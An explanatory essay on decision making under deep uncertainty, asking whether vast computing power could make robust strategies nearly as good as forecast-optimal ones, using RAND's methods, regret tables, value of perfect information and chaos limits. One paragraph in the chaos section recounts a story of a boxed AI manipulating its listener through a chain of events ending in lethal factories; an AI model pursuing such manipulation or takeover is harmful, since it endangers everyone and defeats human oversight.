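# Can massive computation bring robust strategies close to the performance of forecast-optimal ones?

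## Robust strategies, forecast-optimal strategies and the gap between them

A forecast-optimal strategy is the one with the best expected result if the planner's forecast of the future is correct. A robust strategy performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. It usually earns less than the forecast-optimal strategy when the forecast is right, but it usually loses less when the forecast is badly wrong.

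Robust strategies therefore give up some performance, and more computing might reduce that loss. A planner with vastly more computing power than anyone has now could search many more strategies and simulate many more futures. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. People argue about that case mostly in essays and forum exchanges. The evidence comes from planning studies, decision theory and the philosophy of modelling, and much of it predates the argument about AI.

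### Predicting first, or testing first

Most formal planning starts from a forecast. The planner chooses a model of the system, assigns probabilities to its inputs, computes the expected result of each strategy and picks the strategy with the best one. RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, calls this "predict-then-act" analysis in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. The approach is attractive because, if the forecast is correct, no other strategy has a better expected result.

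In the alternative approach, the planner starts with a proposed strategy, runs it through a great many possible futures, looks for the ones in which it fails, and then repairs or replaces it. Robert Lempert of RAND has spent three decades developing this approach. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he writes that the tools experts most commonly bring to policy debates still rely on prediction, which can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when conditions are complex and deeply uncertain. *Lost in Projection*, a review of climate risk and vulnerability assessments, gives some support to his claim about how common prediction is. Only two of the assessments (8.3%) showed how to bring deep uncertainty into decisions about adaptation. Gibraltar supplied a clear example, as its planners worked from the territory's vulnerability instead of from the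 impacts expected under a single emissions scenario.

RAND's turn away from prediction goes back to an argument over computer simulations of combat. In the early 1980s its analysts were putting a lot of effort into these simulations, which they hoped would inform decisions about weapons and strategy. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces would meet, and the voyage left time for an analysis, so colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their models existed to provide insight, not predictions. The skeptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody would trust the models' predictions.

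Nobody made the forecast, so the episode doesn't show how accurate the simulations were. It did show that there was no account of how an unreliable model could be useful. Researchers at RAND later answered that the skeptics had asked the wrong question. Britain needed to decide which ships and aircraft to send and how to use them, and a model might help with that choice without predicting the course of the war.

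In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), the RAND computer scientist Steven Bankes distinguished two uses of models. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system and, once validated, can be used as a substitute for it. An exploratory model can't be used that way. Analysts run exploratory models many times under many assumptions to see what follows from each, instead of using one model to predict. Each run is a computational experiment that shows how the world would behave if a particular set of guesses were correct.

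Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, had already argued that policy models rarely qualify as consolidative because modellers cannot check their predictions by experiment. Nobody can stage a world war several times to check a combat simulation, for example. He did not blame size or poor software, since engineers had used primitive tools to build very large and highly successful models, such as digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions. Those models succeeded because engineers could check their predictions by experiment. Modellers who lack such checks tend to add detail instead, which Bankes called a false reductionism because detail makes a model look realistic without validating it.

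A bigger computer can run a more detailed model, but the extra detail does not show that the model is right. It can also run a wider variety of models, which is the use Bankes favoured. He wanted analysts to search for conclusions that hold in every plausible model. He thought growing computer power made the attempt practical, though he conceded that exploration "cannot make the uncertain certain" and that a complete search is generally impossible.

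### The elements of Robust Decision Making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, built a planning method on this idea. They meant it for deep uncertainty, a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system or the probabilities of its inputs. (Their own definition also covers disagreement over how to value the outcomes.) The method, which RAND calls Robust Decision Making, has four elements:

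- Consider a large ensemble of scenarios, from hundreds to millions, each pairing one possible future with one strategy. A future counts as plausible unless something already known refutes it. Leaving out a future that matters does more harm than letting in an impossible one, because analysts can inspect a suspicious case later and strike it out.
- Seek robust strategies and not optimal ones. The test is whether a strategy does well enough across the ensemble, including by the standards of people who value different outcomes.
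- Use adaptive strategies to get robustness. An adaptive strategy is a rule that fixes what to do next depending on what the planner has observed so far. A firm that tries a product in a test market, expands if it sells and withdraws if it doesn't is following one.
- Let people and computers work in turns. People propose a strategy, the computer hunts for futures that break it, and people revise the strategy or question whether those futures are plausible.

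The case for robust strategies depends heavily on the ensemble of scenarios. Lempert and colleagues argue that a diverse enough ensemble will most likely contain a useful approximation of the actual future, so a claim true of every member will also be true of that future. This hope is reasonable but open to criticism, because the planner cannot confirm it beforehand, and a million scenarios drawn from one badly conceived model may all be wrong in the same direction.

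An early application shows both the strength of the method and this weakness. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) demonstrates the method on a choice of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that Robalino and Lempert analysed in 2000. Their model of how new energy technologies spread had thirty uncertain inputs. A search algorithm looked for the most diverse combinations of inputs consistent with economic theory and the historical record, and it returned 1,611 futures. All of them reproduced the history from 1950 to 2000, but their projections of mid-twenty-first-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

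Robalino and Lempert ran four policies through all of these futures: no action, taxes alone, subsidies alone, and both together. Taxes alone did best if climate damage was small and few obstacles slowed the spread of new technology. The combination did best otherwise. It was robust because, when it did worse than taxes alone, the shortfall was small compared with its advantage in other futures. The researchers then used the search algorithm to look for counter-examples among inputs they had not yet examined. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is decent evidence about the model, but not about futures the model can't represent.

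### Regret

The word for what a strategy "gives up" is regret: the difference between the best result possible in a given future and the result the chosen strategy gets there. For strategy *s* in future *f*,

regret(*s*, *f*) = max over all strategies *s′* of payoff(*s′*, *f*) − payoff(*s*, *f*).

For example, a hypothetical company must decide what kind of plant to build before it knows whether demand will be low or high. An expandable plant costs a little more than a small one. The company can enlarge it later, but the total cost will be higher than if it had built a large plant at the start.

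| Plant | Payoff, low demand | Payoff, high demand | Regret, low demand | Regret, high demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Large | 20 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Expandable | 55 | 85 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

If demand is low, the best possible payoff is 60, from the small plant, so the large plant has a regret of 60 − 20 = 40 and the expandable one a regret of 5. If demand is high, the best possible payoff is 100, from the large plant, and the regrets are 40 for the small plant and 15 for the expandable one. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage formulated around 1950, is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. In this example that strategy is the expandable plant, even though it is not the best choice in either future.

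Planners can define robustness in more than one way. A planner who cares only about the worst payoff would build the small plant, which never earns less than 60. Minimax regret also has known faults, several of which Savage himself described. Lempert and colleagues note that it can be too sensitive to very unlikely disasters, and that members of a group can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to each future. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making often count the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below some threshold instead. With a threshold of 15, the expandable plant passes in both futures and each of its rivals fails in one.

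Another fault, which matters more once large searches are used, is that regret depends on which strategies are available. Suppose an engineer thinks of a fourth plant, a huge one that loses 10 if demand is low and earns 160 if demand is high. The best payoff under high demand is now 160, and the largest regrets become 100 for the small plant, 60 for the large, 75 for the expandable and 70 for the huge one. Minimax regret now picks the large plant, so adding the huge plant has changed the decision even though nobody builds it. The expandable plant's largest regret has risen from 15 to 75, although its payoffs have not changed. A computer that finds more strategies can therefore improve the planner's options and raise the benchmark at the same time, so measured regret may rise while actual results improve.

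### Three benchmarks

The gap is how far a robust strategy falls short of a stated benchmark. People often compare robust strategies with "the optimum" without saying which of at least three possible optima they mean.

Regret compares a strategy with perfect foresight, where the planner knows the actual future before choosing. A much less demanding benchmark is the optimum for the true probabilities, where the planner knows how likely high demand is but not whether it will happen. A third benchmark is the optimum for the best available forecast, which is what a planner following predict-then-act gets in practice. It matches the optimum for the true probabilities if the forecast is correct, but otherwise may fall well below it.

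Suppose the company's forecasters put the chance of high demand at 90%. The large plant is then forecast-optimal, with an expected payoff of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 92, against 82 for the expandable plant and 60 for the small one. The company's actual expected payoff depends on the true chance of high demand, as the following averages show.

| | True chance of high demand 90% | True chance of high demand 50% |
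|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 96 | 80 |
| Optimum for the true probabilities | 92 (large) | 70 (expandable) |
| Optimum for the 90% forecast | 92 (large) | 60 (large) |
| Minimax regret choice | 82 (expandable) | 70 (expandable) |

With a correct forecast, the robust choice falls 14 short of perfect foresight and 10 short of both the forecast-optimal plant and the optimum for the true probabilities. If the true chance is 50%, the robust choice falls 10 short of perfect foresight, matches the optimum for the true probabilities and beats the forecast-optimal plant by 10. So a robust strategy can do better than a forecast-optimal one when the forecast is wrong, without any extra computing.

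The two plants have the same expected payoff when 20 + 80*p* = 55 + 30*p*, where *p* is the true chance of high demand, so *p* = 70%. The large plant is therefore still the better bet even if the forecasters are almost twenty percentage points too optimistic.

Robustness does not always help when the forecast is wrong, either. Suppose the expandable plant were more expensive, so that it earned 40 and 70 instead of 55 and 85. Its largest regret would be 30, still the smallest of the three, so the rule would still pick it. But at a true chance of 50%, it would earn 55 on average, while the large plant would earn 60. The robust strategy won in the original table because somebody had found a cheap hedge. More search might help find such hedges, and much of the optimism about computing is based on that possibility.

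Defining an optimum for the true probabilities assumes that true probabilities exist. That is often a fair assumption for machine failures or rainfall, but it is less clear what "true probabilities" means for a technology nobody has built yet. The parties to a decision about such a technology may also never agree on a figure.

### What the two positions disagree about

A robust strategy can fall short for several reasons, and computing power affects them very differently. One is search error, the loss from not finding the best strategy for the models in use. A company that never thinks of the expandable plant gives up 10 on average when the true chance of high demand is 50%, and a better search would recover that loss.

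Sampling error is the loss from simulating too few futures to judge strategies accurately. Suppose the company has a correct model in which high demand has a 60% chance, but it can learn that chance only by running the model. The expandable plant is the best choice, at 73 against 68 for the large one. With ten runs, there is about a one in six chance that eight or more will show high demand, which would lead the company to build the large plant by mistake. With a thousand runs, this mistake almost never happens.

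Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which of several models, if any, describes the real system. If one market model implies a 90% chance of high demand and another implies 50%, running each a billion times makes both estimates very precise but provides no way to choose between them. Structural model error is a difference between a model's equations and those of the real system that no choice of parameter values can remove. For example, a model in which demand stays permanently at one of two levels cannot represent a market that booms for three years and then collapses, whatever parameter values the company chooses.

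The information floor is the part of the gap that remains after unlimited search, because the planner lacks information about the future. At a true chance of 50%, the best of the three plants earns 70, while perfect foresight would earn 80, and further search among those plants cannot recover the difference of 10.

Optimists about computation think most of today's gap between robust and forecast-optimal strategies comes from search error and sampling error, because human planners compare only a few strategies in a few thousand futures. In their view, a planner with vastly more computing power could find strategies that adapt to early signs well enough to nearly match the results of planning with a correct forecast.

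Skeptics hold that most of the gap comes from not knowing which model is true and which future is coming. They argue that more computing would solve the modeled problem more exactly without helping the planner learn whether the models resemble the world.

Lempert and colleagues, who developed Robust Decision Making, wrote that the computer "will not solve the intractable problems of prediction", but in the same book they expected it to transform long-term planning.

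Both sides can accept that search error and missing information each contribute to the gap, so much of their disagreement is about how much each contributes. Studies can measure how much of the gap in real planning problems disappears when analysts search harder, at least within their own models. The two sides also disagree about adaptive strategies. Waiting and reacting can replace foresight only if the warning comes before the expensive commitment and the planner can still change course at that point. How often both conditions hold probably differs a lot between, say, managing a reservoir and planning for an arms race.

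Optimists and skeptics also disagree about the models. The optimists' case requires at least one model in the set to be close enough to reality for the purpose at hand. Skeptics expect the real future to fall outside the set when the stakes are highest. A very capable reasoner might also write better models, or learn from existing records what other people would need new measurements to find out. If so, more computation could supply some of the information that now seems to be missing, and the part of the gap that remains for lack of information would be smaller than today's planners would estimate.

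Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Hardly any strategy chosen in advance can match perfect foresight, so skeptics can easily defend their view against that benchmark. Optimists may have an easy case if the benchmark is the optimal strategy for the best available forecast, because a simple hedge can outperform that strategy when the forecast is bad enough. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a robust strategy can come close to the optimum for the true probabilities. To do so, a planner who doesn't know those probabilities must either learn them or find a strategy that hardly depends on them.

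## The case that more computation narrows the gap

Lempert makes a historical argument for computation. Analysts developed the standard methods of decision and risk analysis in the 1950s and 1960s, when computing was slow and expensive. He writes that this "relative computational poverty" made a virtue of methods that recommend a single best answer based on a single best-estimate forecast. Computing is now cheap enough to run many strategies through many futures, an approach he thinks suits complicated policy problems much better.

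Even the studies that took up this idea have searched few of the possible policies and futures. Robalino and Lempert's study of carbon taxes and subsidies covered only 6,444 combinations of a policy and a future. If each of their model's thirty uncertain inputs could take only two values, there would be more than a billion possible futures, and governments can set taxes and subsidies in far more ways than the four the study compared.

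This history explains why planners got used to optimizing for one forecast, but it doesn't show that doing so makes their plans much worse. Theoretical arguments that don't depend on the price of computing also support choosing the best expected result. So the optimists still have to show that some strategies do nearly as well without a good forecast, and that a computer could find them.

### Planning around what nobody can predict

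In the debate about AI, the main objection to this has come from physics. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagined a superintelligence with arbitrarily large computing power and memory, bound only by physical law. They argued that its performance would still be tightly limited in chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially. For example, simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the location's climate records.

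Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated such a ceiling for a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the next. If the ball is off course by a small distance *d*, it hits the curved edge where the slope differs by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles that angle, and on the way to the next disk the error grows to at least 2*L*/*R* times *d*, which is five times the original. After *N* bounces,

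error ≥ (2*L*/*R*)^*N* × *d* = 5^*N* × *d*.

An error the size of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four predictable bounces, and computing power doesn't appear in the formula.

The calculation looks right, given its assumptions. But Heninger also concluded that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well, and his own essay has a counterexample. Professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up ramps that score points and return it. They mostly keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the board, so they rarely need to predict where it would go after twelve bounces.

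Several commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, built on this concession. One argued that a capable planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another, responding to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, pointed out that people already deal with chaotic weather this way. They forecast it as far as they can and also develop ways to handle whatever comes.

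This exchange reflects a disagreement about what intelligence is for. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* assumes that the primary function of cognition is to predict the future and plan from those predictions. If that's right, a limit on prediction is more or less a limit on planning. The LessWrong reader rejected this premise and described intelligence as acting to make intended outcomes more likely. Robust planning supports the second view, because a good hedge can raise the chance of an acceptable result without anyone knowing which future is coming.

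Chaos also limits a planner less than the pinball example suggests. Heninger and Johnson accept that in relatively simple chaotic systems the statistics of the motion are often predictable even when the motion isn't, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people can. Those statistics may be enough for a robust strategy. For example, an engineer who knows how often a river rises above a certain level can choose the height of a flood wall without knowing the date of the next flood. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. If the river were like that, the engineer couldn't rely on the known flood frequency.

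Other critics argued that a planner can often control what it can't predict. Fusion researchers hold extremely chaotic plasmas together with control systems that correct small deviations before they grow, so the systems need to predict only a very short time ahead. Fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can partly replace one another. This argument works well for machines, but computing supplies only part of what such control needs. It also requires sensors, magnets and the ability to act again a moment later, whereas a government choosing where to put a dam can't make rapid small corrections.

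Another reply was that the argument from chaos, which holds that chaos is common and plans need predictions, would also imply that humans can't plan well. Yet people have achieved a lot by finding the parts of the world that are regular. To put a useful limit on a superintelligence, a critic would have to show that people have already found most of the regularity there is, and nobody has shown this. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly argues that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't imply that humans are anywhere near them.

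I think this reply succeeds as a rebuttal, though nobody has shown that a lot of regularity remains, either.

*The Structure of Opacity*, a skeptical essay from 2025, concedes that a superintelligence could extend the range of forecasts, improve probability estimates and "find interventions robust across many possible futures". The essay also helps explain why the question is hard to settle. No general procedure can decide whether a process has a shortcut, so often the only way to find out is to look for one.

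Chaos rules out some plans. AI Impacts describes a story people tell about advanced AI, in which a machine in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in factories that can kill everyone. Such a plan would fail because some link in the chain would depend on a chaotic system. The plan is extremely fragile, since it works in only one future. But AI Impacts also notes that this argument is not a crux for many people.

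Arguments from 2025 and 2026 about how powerful AI will become bear on the gap less directly. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that speed limits apply at every stage between a better AI method and its use across the economy. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make moot any calculations about what AI can't possibly do. It also disputes the thesis, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, disputes the pair's empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

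None of this measures how much of the gap a better search would close. Self-improvement can't raise Heninger's twelve-bounce limit, because it applies to any intelligence. But self-improvement could overturn a claim that no good robust strategy exists for some problem, since such a claim often means only that people haven't found one.

### How a computer searches for robust strategies

The search repeats a few steps:

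1. Generate candidate strategies. Some come from plans already under discussion, some from optimizing for each of several forecasts, and some from simple rules that cover a wide range of possibilities.
2. Simulate each candidate in many futures and store the results. The model only has to run forwards, so it doesn't need equations that anyone can solve for the best answer. Separate computers can also do separate runs at the same time.
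3. Locate the futures in which a strategy fails. Statistical algorithms look for a few conditions that separate its failures from its successes, such as fast growth in demand combined with expensive fuel. Practitioners call this scenario discovery.
4. Modify the strategy. The planner might add a hedge, or choose a trend to monitor and an action to take if it crosses some level.
5. Test the new version, including in futures picked to break it, and repeat.

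More computing obviously helps with the simulations. It can also help with generating and modifying strategies, which analysts have often done by judgment.

The company choosing a plant could use this method. Suppose it finds that the expandable plant's largest regret comes from the cost of enlarging the plant. It then tries many other designs and finds one, built from identical modules, that earns 58 and 94.

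| Plant | Payoff, low demand | Payoff, high demand | Largest regret | Expected payoff, 50% chance of high demand | Expected payoff, 90% chance of high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Large | 20 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 92 |
| Expandable | 55 | 85 | 15 | 70 | 82 |
| Modular | 58 | 94 | 6 | 76 | 90.4 |
| Perfect foresight | 60 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 96 |

At even odds, the modular plant's expected payoff is 76, compared with 70 for the expandable plant and 80 with perfect foresight, so the search has closed 6 points of the 10-point gap. If the forecasters correctly put the chance of high demand at 90%, the large plant is still the best choice, but the robust choice now falls only 1.6 short of it instead of 10. The forecast also matters less, because the large plant is now the better choice only when the chance of high demand is above about 86%, up from 70%.

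A general result lies behind these numbers, and it is probably the optimists' best argument. Whatever the true probabilities are, a strategy's average shortfall from perfect foresight is an average of its regrets, so it can't be larger than its largest regret. The optimum for the true probabilities can't beat perfect foresight, so the modular plant must come within 6 points of that optimum, even if the company never learns the probabilities. If a search can find a strategy whose largest regret is small, the planner has little to gain from a better forecast.

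This guarantee covers only the futures in the set, and only if the model's payoffs are correct. The largest regret must also still be small after the search has finished adding strategies, since a new design can raise the benchmark. The modular plant leaves the benchmark unchanged because it doesn't beat the best existing plant in either future.

Planners who rely on forecasts can also use the new design. Given a correct forecast of even odds, they would have made the same choice as robust planners both before the search (the expandable plant) and after it (the modular one). At those odds, the search brings both kinds of planner closer to perfect foresight, but the gap between them stays at zero. At 90%, the search brings the robust choice closer to the forecast-optimal one.

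The modular plant is hypothetical, and a real company might search for years without finding anything like it. Studies of water systems have measured the gains from larger searches in practice.

### The number of strategies to search

Planners often narrow their options before running any simulations. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, give the example of a carmaker deciding whether to make or buy batteries, which chemistries to support, which suppliers and routes to use, how much stock to hold and what contracts to sign. These choices affect one another, so the carmaker can't settle them one at a time. They may combine into thousands of strategies, most of which nobody formulates, let alone tests.

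Kozlova and colleagues instead draw combinations of choices at random and simulate them together with random values of the uncertain inputs. They tried this on a manufacturing upgrade, a strategy for mergers and acquisitions, and a mortgage. In these cases they found choices that unexpectedly worked well together, and strategies that hadn't been apparent as alternatives at the start. To compare complete combinations, they recommend a sample of

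*N* = 100 × (number of combinations) × (number of uncertain inputs + 1).

As a rule of thumb, a comparison with a thousand combinations and nine uncertain inputs takes a million runs, with more advised if rare events matter. This gives a rough idea of how quickly a thorough comparison uses up computing power.

There are far more adaptive strategies than fixed plans. Suppose a company chooses to build, wait or withdraw at each of four stages, and gets a yes/no signal after each stage about whether demand is growing. A fixed plan specifies one action per stage, so there are 3^4 = 81 plans. An adaptive strategy specifies an action for every sequence of signals the company might have seen. There is one possible sequence at the first stage (no signals yet), two at the second, four at the third and eight at the fourth, which makes 15. That gives 3^15, or about 14 million, adaptive strategies.

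| Stages | Fixed plans | Situations an adaptive strategy must cover | Adaptive strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 15 | 14,348,907 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,023 | 3^1023, or about 10^488 |

Every fixed plan is also an adaptive strategy that ignores the signals, so the best adaptive strategy is at least as good as the best fixed plan if watching the signals costs nothing. Most adaptive strategies are useless, such as those that build when demand is shrinking and withdraw when it's growing, so the total number of possible strategies is a poor guide to how many good ones remain undiscovered. But because that number is so large, analysts who compare a few dozen by hand have examined almost none of the possibilities.

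No computer could try every possible strategy. A machine that had tested 10^50 strategies every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^68 by now. Even a superintelligence would need a search that exploits some structure in the problem.

Finding the best strategy is easy in some cases. If the planner has one model and knows the probabilities, it can start from the last stage, find the best action in each situation, and work backwards. Ten stages then require only 1,023 choices among three actions, which a laptop can handle. Under deep uncertainty, the planner has no agreed probabilities to average over. Tests such as counting the futures in which regret stays below a threshold also depend on a strategy's combined results across all stages, so the planner can't choose actions for each stage separately in the same simple way.

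Evolutionary search is one way to look for good strategies. It starts with a varied population of strategies, scores each one across many futures and keeps the better ones. It then makes new strategies by combining parts of the survivors and changing some details at random, and repeats the process over many generations. Analysts can also shrink the problem by searching only among simple rules, such as "add a module when demand has stayed above *x* for *y* years". The computer then only has to find good values of *x* and *y*, but it will miss any strategy that doesn't fit the rule.

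As early as 1994, *Exploratory modeling*, a RAND paper, described a prototype that automated exploratory modeling and could use evolutionary programming to discover policy options with desirable characteristics. Evolutionary search doesn't guarantee the best strategy, and it can get stuck on one that no small change improves. More computing power makes getting stuck less likely, because analysts can use larger populations of candidate strategies and restart the search from more starting points.

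### Language models as builders of exploratory models

All of this requires an existing model, and building one often takes a lot of work because researchers have to turn what residents, officials and companies tell them into equations and code. If language models can do part of that work, planners could build more models as well as run them more often.

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two standard kinds of planning problem. In one, a community has to limit the pollution it releases into a lake, because pollution above a threshold can cause lasting damage. In the other, a wind-power producer bids in an electricity market. The language model first turned a plain description into a list of variables, uncertainties and objectives. It then added the perspectives of different parties, combined them into one model and wrote that model in Python, ready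 for existing exploratory modeling software.

People checked the output at each step and asked for corrections. The first step needed an average of 0.8 rounds of correction when the original description was detailed. It needed 4.5 rounds for a brief description of the electricity market, because the researchers had to supply details such as the penalty for delivering less power than promised.

The code also had errors. In the lake problem, the program looked for an uncertain input among the constants, miscalculated the pollution threshold, and got the distribution of natural pollution wrong. Treating an uncertain input as a constant is particularly bad in this kind of work because the planner would never test what happens if it changes. The researchers' tests caught these errors, and the final programs passed. But the researchers had reference versions of both problems to compare against,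 which a planner with a new problem wouldn't have.

The comparison may also understate the language model's usefulness. Given the brief description, it suggested that some of the market's constants might shift over the long term, and the researchers had it remove this because the reference model had no such shifts. That suggestion might have been useful in real planning. Still, Pei and colleagues regard language models as decision aids, not stand-alone planners, because the models' reasoning over many steps is unreliable. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still need a way to catch those that remain.

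*Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models* (2025) covers problems with two-stage decisions, in which the planner acts, sees what happens and then adjusts. This is the simplest kind of adaptive strategy. The paper lists rapid testing of many scenarios among the benefits of automating their formulation. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) raises the possibility that language models could propose mechanisms and identify assumptions as well as calculate answers.

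That would help with running a wider variety of models instead of a more detailed one, which is how Bankes favoured using computing. But a hundred models written by the same language model may be less varied than they look. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), which covers simulations of many interacting people or organisations, warns that language models may miss subtle feedbacks and under-represent minority perspectives. If all hundred models leave out the same feedback, that feedback can cause a strategy that passed every test to fail.

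## The case that the remaining loss comes from missing information

Even a planner whose models leave nothing out and that has searched every possible strategy must commit to one before it knows which future will occur. Skeptics argue, and can show with a short proof, that this alone keeps it from performing as well as it would with perfect foresight, however fast its computers are.

### A limit at any computing power

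1. In each possible future *f*, at least one strategy gives the best payoff available there. Call that payoff best(*f*).
2. A strategy *s* chosen in advance can at most match it, so payoff(*s*, *f*) ≤ best(*f*) in every future.
3. Multiply both sides by the probability of each future and add up. The average payoff of *s* is then no higher than the average of best(*f*), which is what perfect foresight earns on average.
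4. The two averages are equal only if *s* never falls short in a future that has some chance of happening, because *s* can't make up for a shortfall by beating best(*f*) somewhere else. So the same strategy must be the best one in practically every future.

None of these steps depends on how the planner found *s* or how long the search took. The proof also covers adaptive strategies, since each adaptive rule is itself a strategy on the list, and strategies that choose at random, since their payoffs are averages of other strategies' payoffs. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) gives another way to see the limit. A planner without perfect foresight solves the same problem as a planner with it, except that the first move must be the same in every future. Adding this constraint can't improve the best achievable result.

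Decision analysts call the shortfall of the best advance strategy the expected value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = average of best(*f*) − highest average payoff of any one strategy.

The expected value of perfect information is the most a planner should pay for a perfect forecast. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, traces the idea to work that Raiffa and Schlaifer published in 1961.

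For the company choosing a plant, it depends on the odds and on whether the search has found the modular design.

| Chance of high demand | Perfect foresight | Best plant before the search | Value of perfect information | Best plant after the search | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 70 | 10 | 76 | 4 |
| 70% | 88 | 76 | 12 | 83.2 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 96 | 92 | 4 | 92 | 4 |

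This table supports both sides. A wider search removed more than half of the shortfall at 50% and 70%, so some of that shortfall came from a missing design rather than missing information. At 90% it removed nothing, because the large plant was the best choice both before and after the search. To eliminate the shortfall at every probability, the company would need a plant that earns 60 under low demand and 100 under high demand, and such a plant may not be physically possible.

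A search can also increase the shortfall by raising the benchmark. At even odds, adding the huge plant to the original three raises the company's best average from 70 to 75, but it raises the average with perfect foresight from 80 to 110. The value of perfect information therefore rises from 10 to 35.

The size of the shortfall depends on how much the best decision changes from one future to another. Aldridge calculates it exactly for a wide class of problems and gives a small example. An activity has a cost per unit that is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 1, where a negative cost is a profit. The planner can run up to one unit of it. The average cost is −0.5, so the planner runs the whole unit and expects a profit of 0.5. With perfect foresight, the planner would skip the activity in the third of cases where the cost is positive. Those cases cost 0.5 on average, so perfect information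 is worth 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

If the uncertainty shrank to a third of its size around the same average, the cost would lie between −1 and 0. The planner would always run the activity, so perfect information would be worth nothing. Uncertainty therefore causes no loss when it doesn't affect the best decision. Aldridge's formula generally requires finding the best decision in every simulated future, so a faster computer can measure the shortfall more accurately, although doing so doesn't reduce it.

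### A floor that needs no probabilities

Under deep uncertainty nobody agrees on the probabilities, so an average over futures may mean little. The skeptics can make the same argument with regret. The lowest possible value of the largest regret is

min over *s* of max over *f* of [best(*f*) − payoff(*s*, *f*)].

The remaining loss is zero only if one strategy is best in every future. For the plants, it was 15 before the search and 6 after. A planner that has compared every available strategy cannot reduce it further.

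The company could do slightly better by randomizing its choice. Suppose it builds the large plant with probability 20% and the expandable one with probability 80%. Its expected regret is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 if demand is low, and 0.8 × 15 = 12 if demand is high. No method can guarantee less than 12 with the original three plants. If the true chance of high demand is 70%, the value of perfect information is 12, so every method has an average regret of at least 12, and its largest regret can't be smaller than its average. With the modular plant, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 5.5.

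Researchers use this kind of argument to prove limits on every possible algorithm. They choose hard probabilities and show that even the best strategy for those probabilities loses a certain amount. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (2026) applies it to the secretary problem, in which an employer sees applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. If the best possible applicant is worth 1, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below 0.152. In the hard case, almost all of the 100,000 applicants are worth nothing. One is worth 0.38, there is a 73% chance that another is worth 0.59, and there is a 46% chance that a third is worth 1. An employer who meets the applicant worth 0.38 often can't tell whether a better one is still to come.

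Planners can choose how much weight to give the benchmark of perfect foresight. Lan (2021), in *Mitigate Overconservatism for Robust Optimization by Adapting to Opportunities*, multiplies best(*f*) by an adjustable number β before subtracting the payoff. With β = 0 the rule maximizes the worst payoff, and with β = 1 it is ordinary minimax regret. In experiments on a trading problem, choosing β to suit the likely opportunities raised the average reward by 4% to 17% over other common criteria. This gain came from a better criterion, so a planner that uses a poor one may lose more than the information floor.

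### Signals that arrive in time

Lan also extends the rule to decisions made in stages, where each choice may depend only on what has happened so far. An adaptive strategy faces the same restriction, so it can lower the floor only if a useful signal arrives before the commitment it is supposed to guide.

Suppose the company can run a market survey before it builds, and the survey identifies the level of demand correctly 80% of the time. If high and low demand are equally likely beforehand, a survey result of high demand raises the chance of high demand to 80%. The large plant then averages 84, against 79 for the expandable one. A result of low demand cuts the chance of high demand to 20%, and the expandable plant is then the best of the original three, at 61. Across both results the company averages 72.5, which reduces its shortfall from perfect foresight from 10 to 7.5.

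If the result comes after construction has started, the shortfall is still 10, because the expandable plant's payoffs already include the benefit of enlarging it late.

The survey has no value if the company can build the modular plant, because that plant is the best choice after either result. The survey would have to be right more than about 86% of the time to change the decision.

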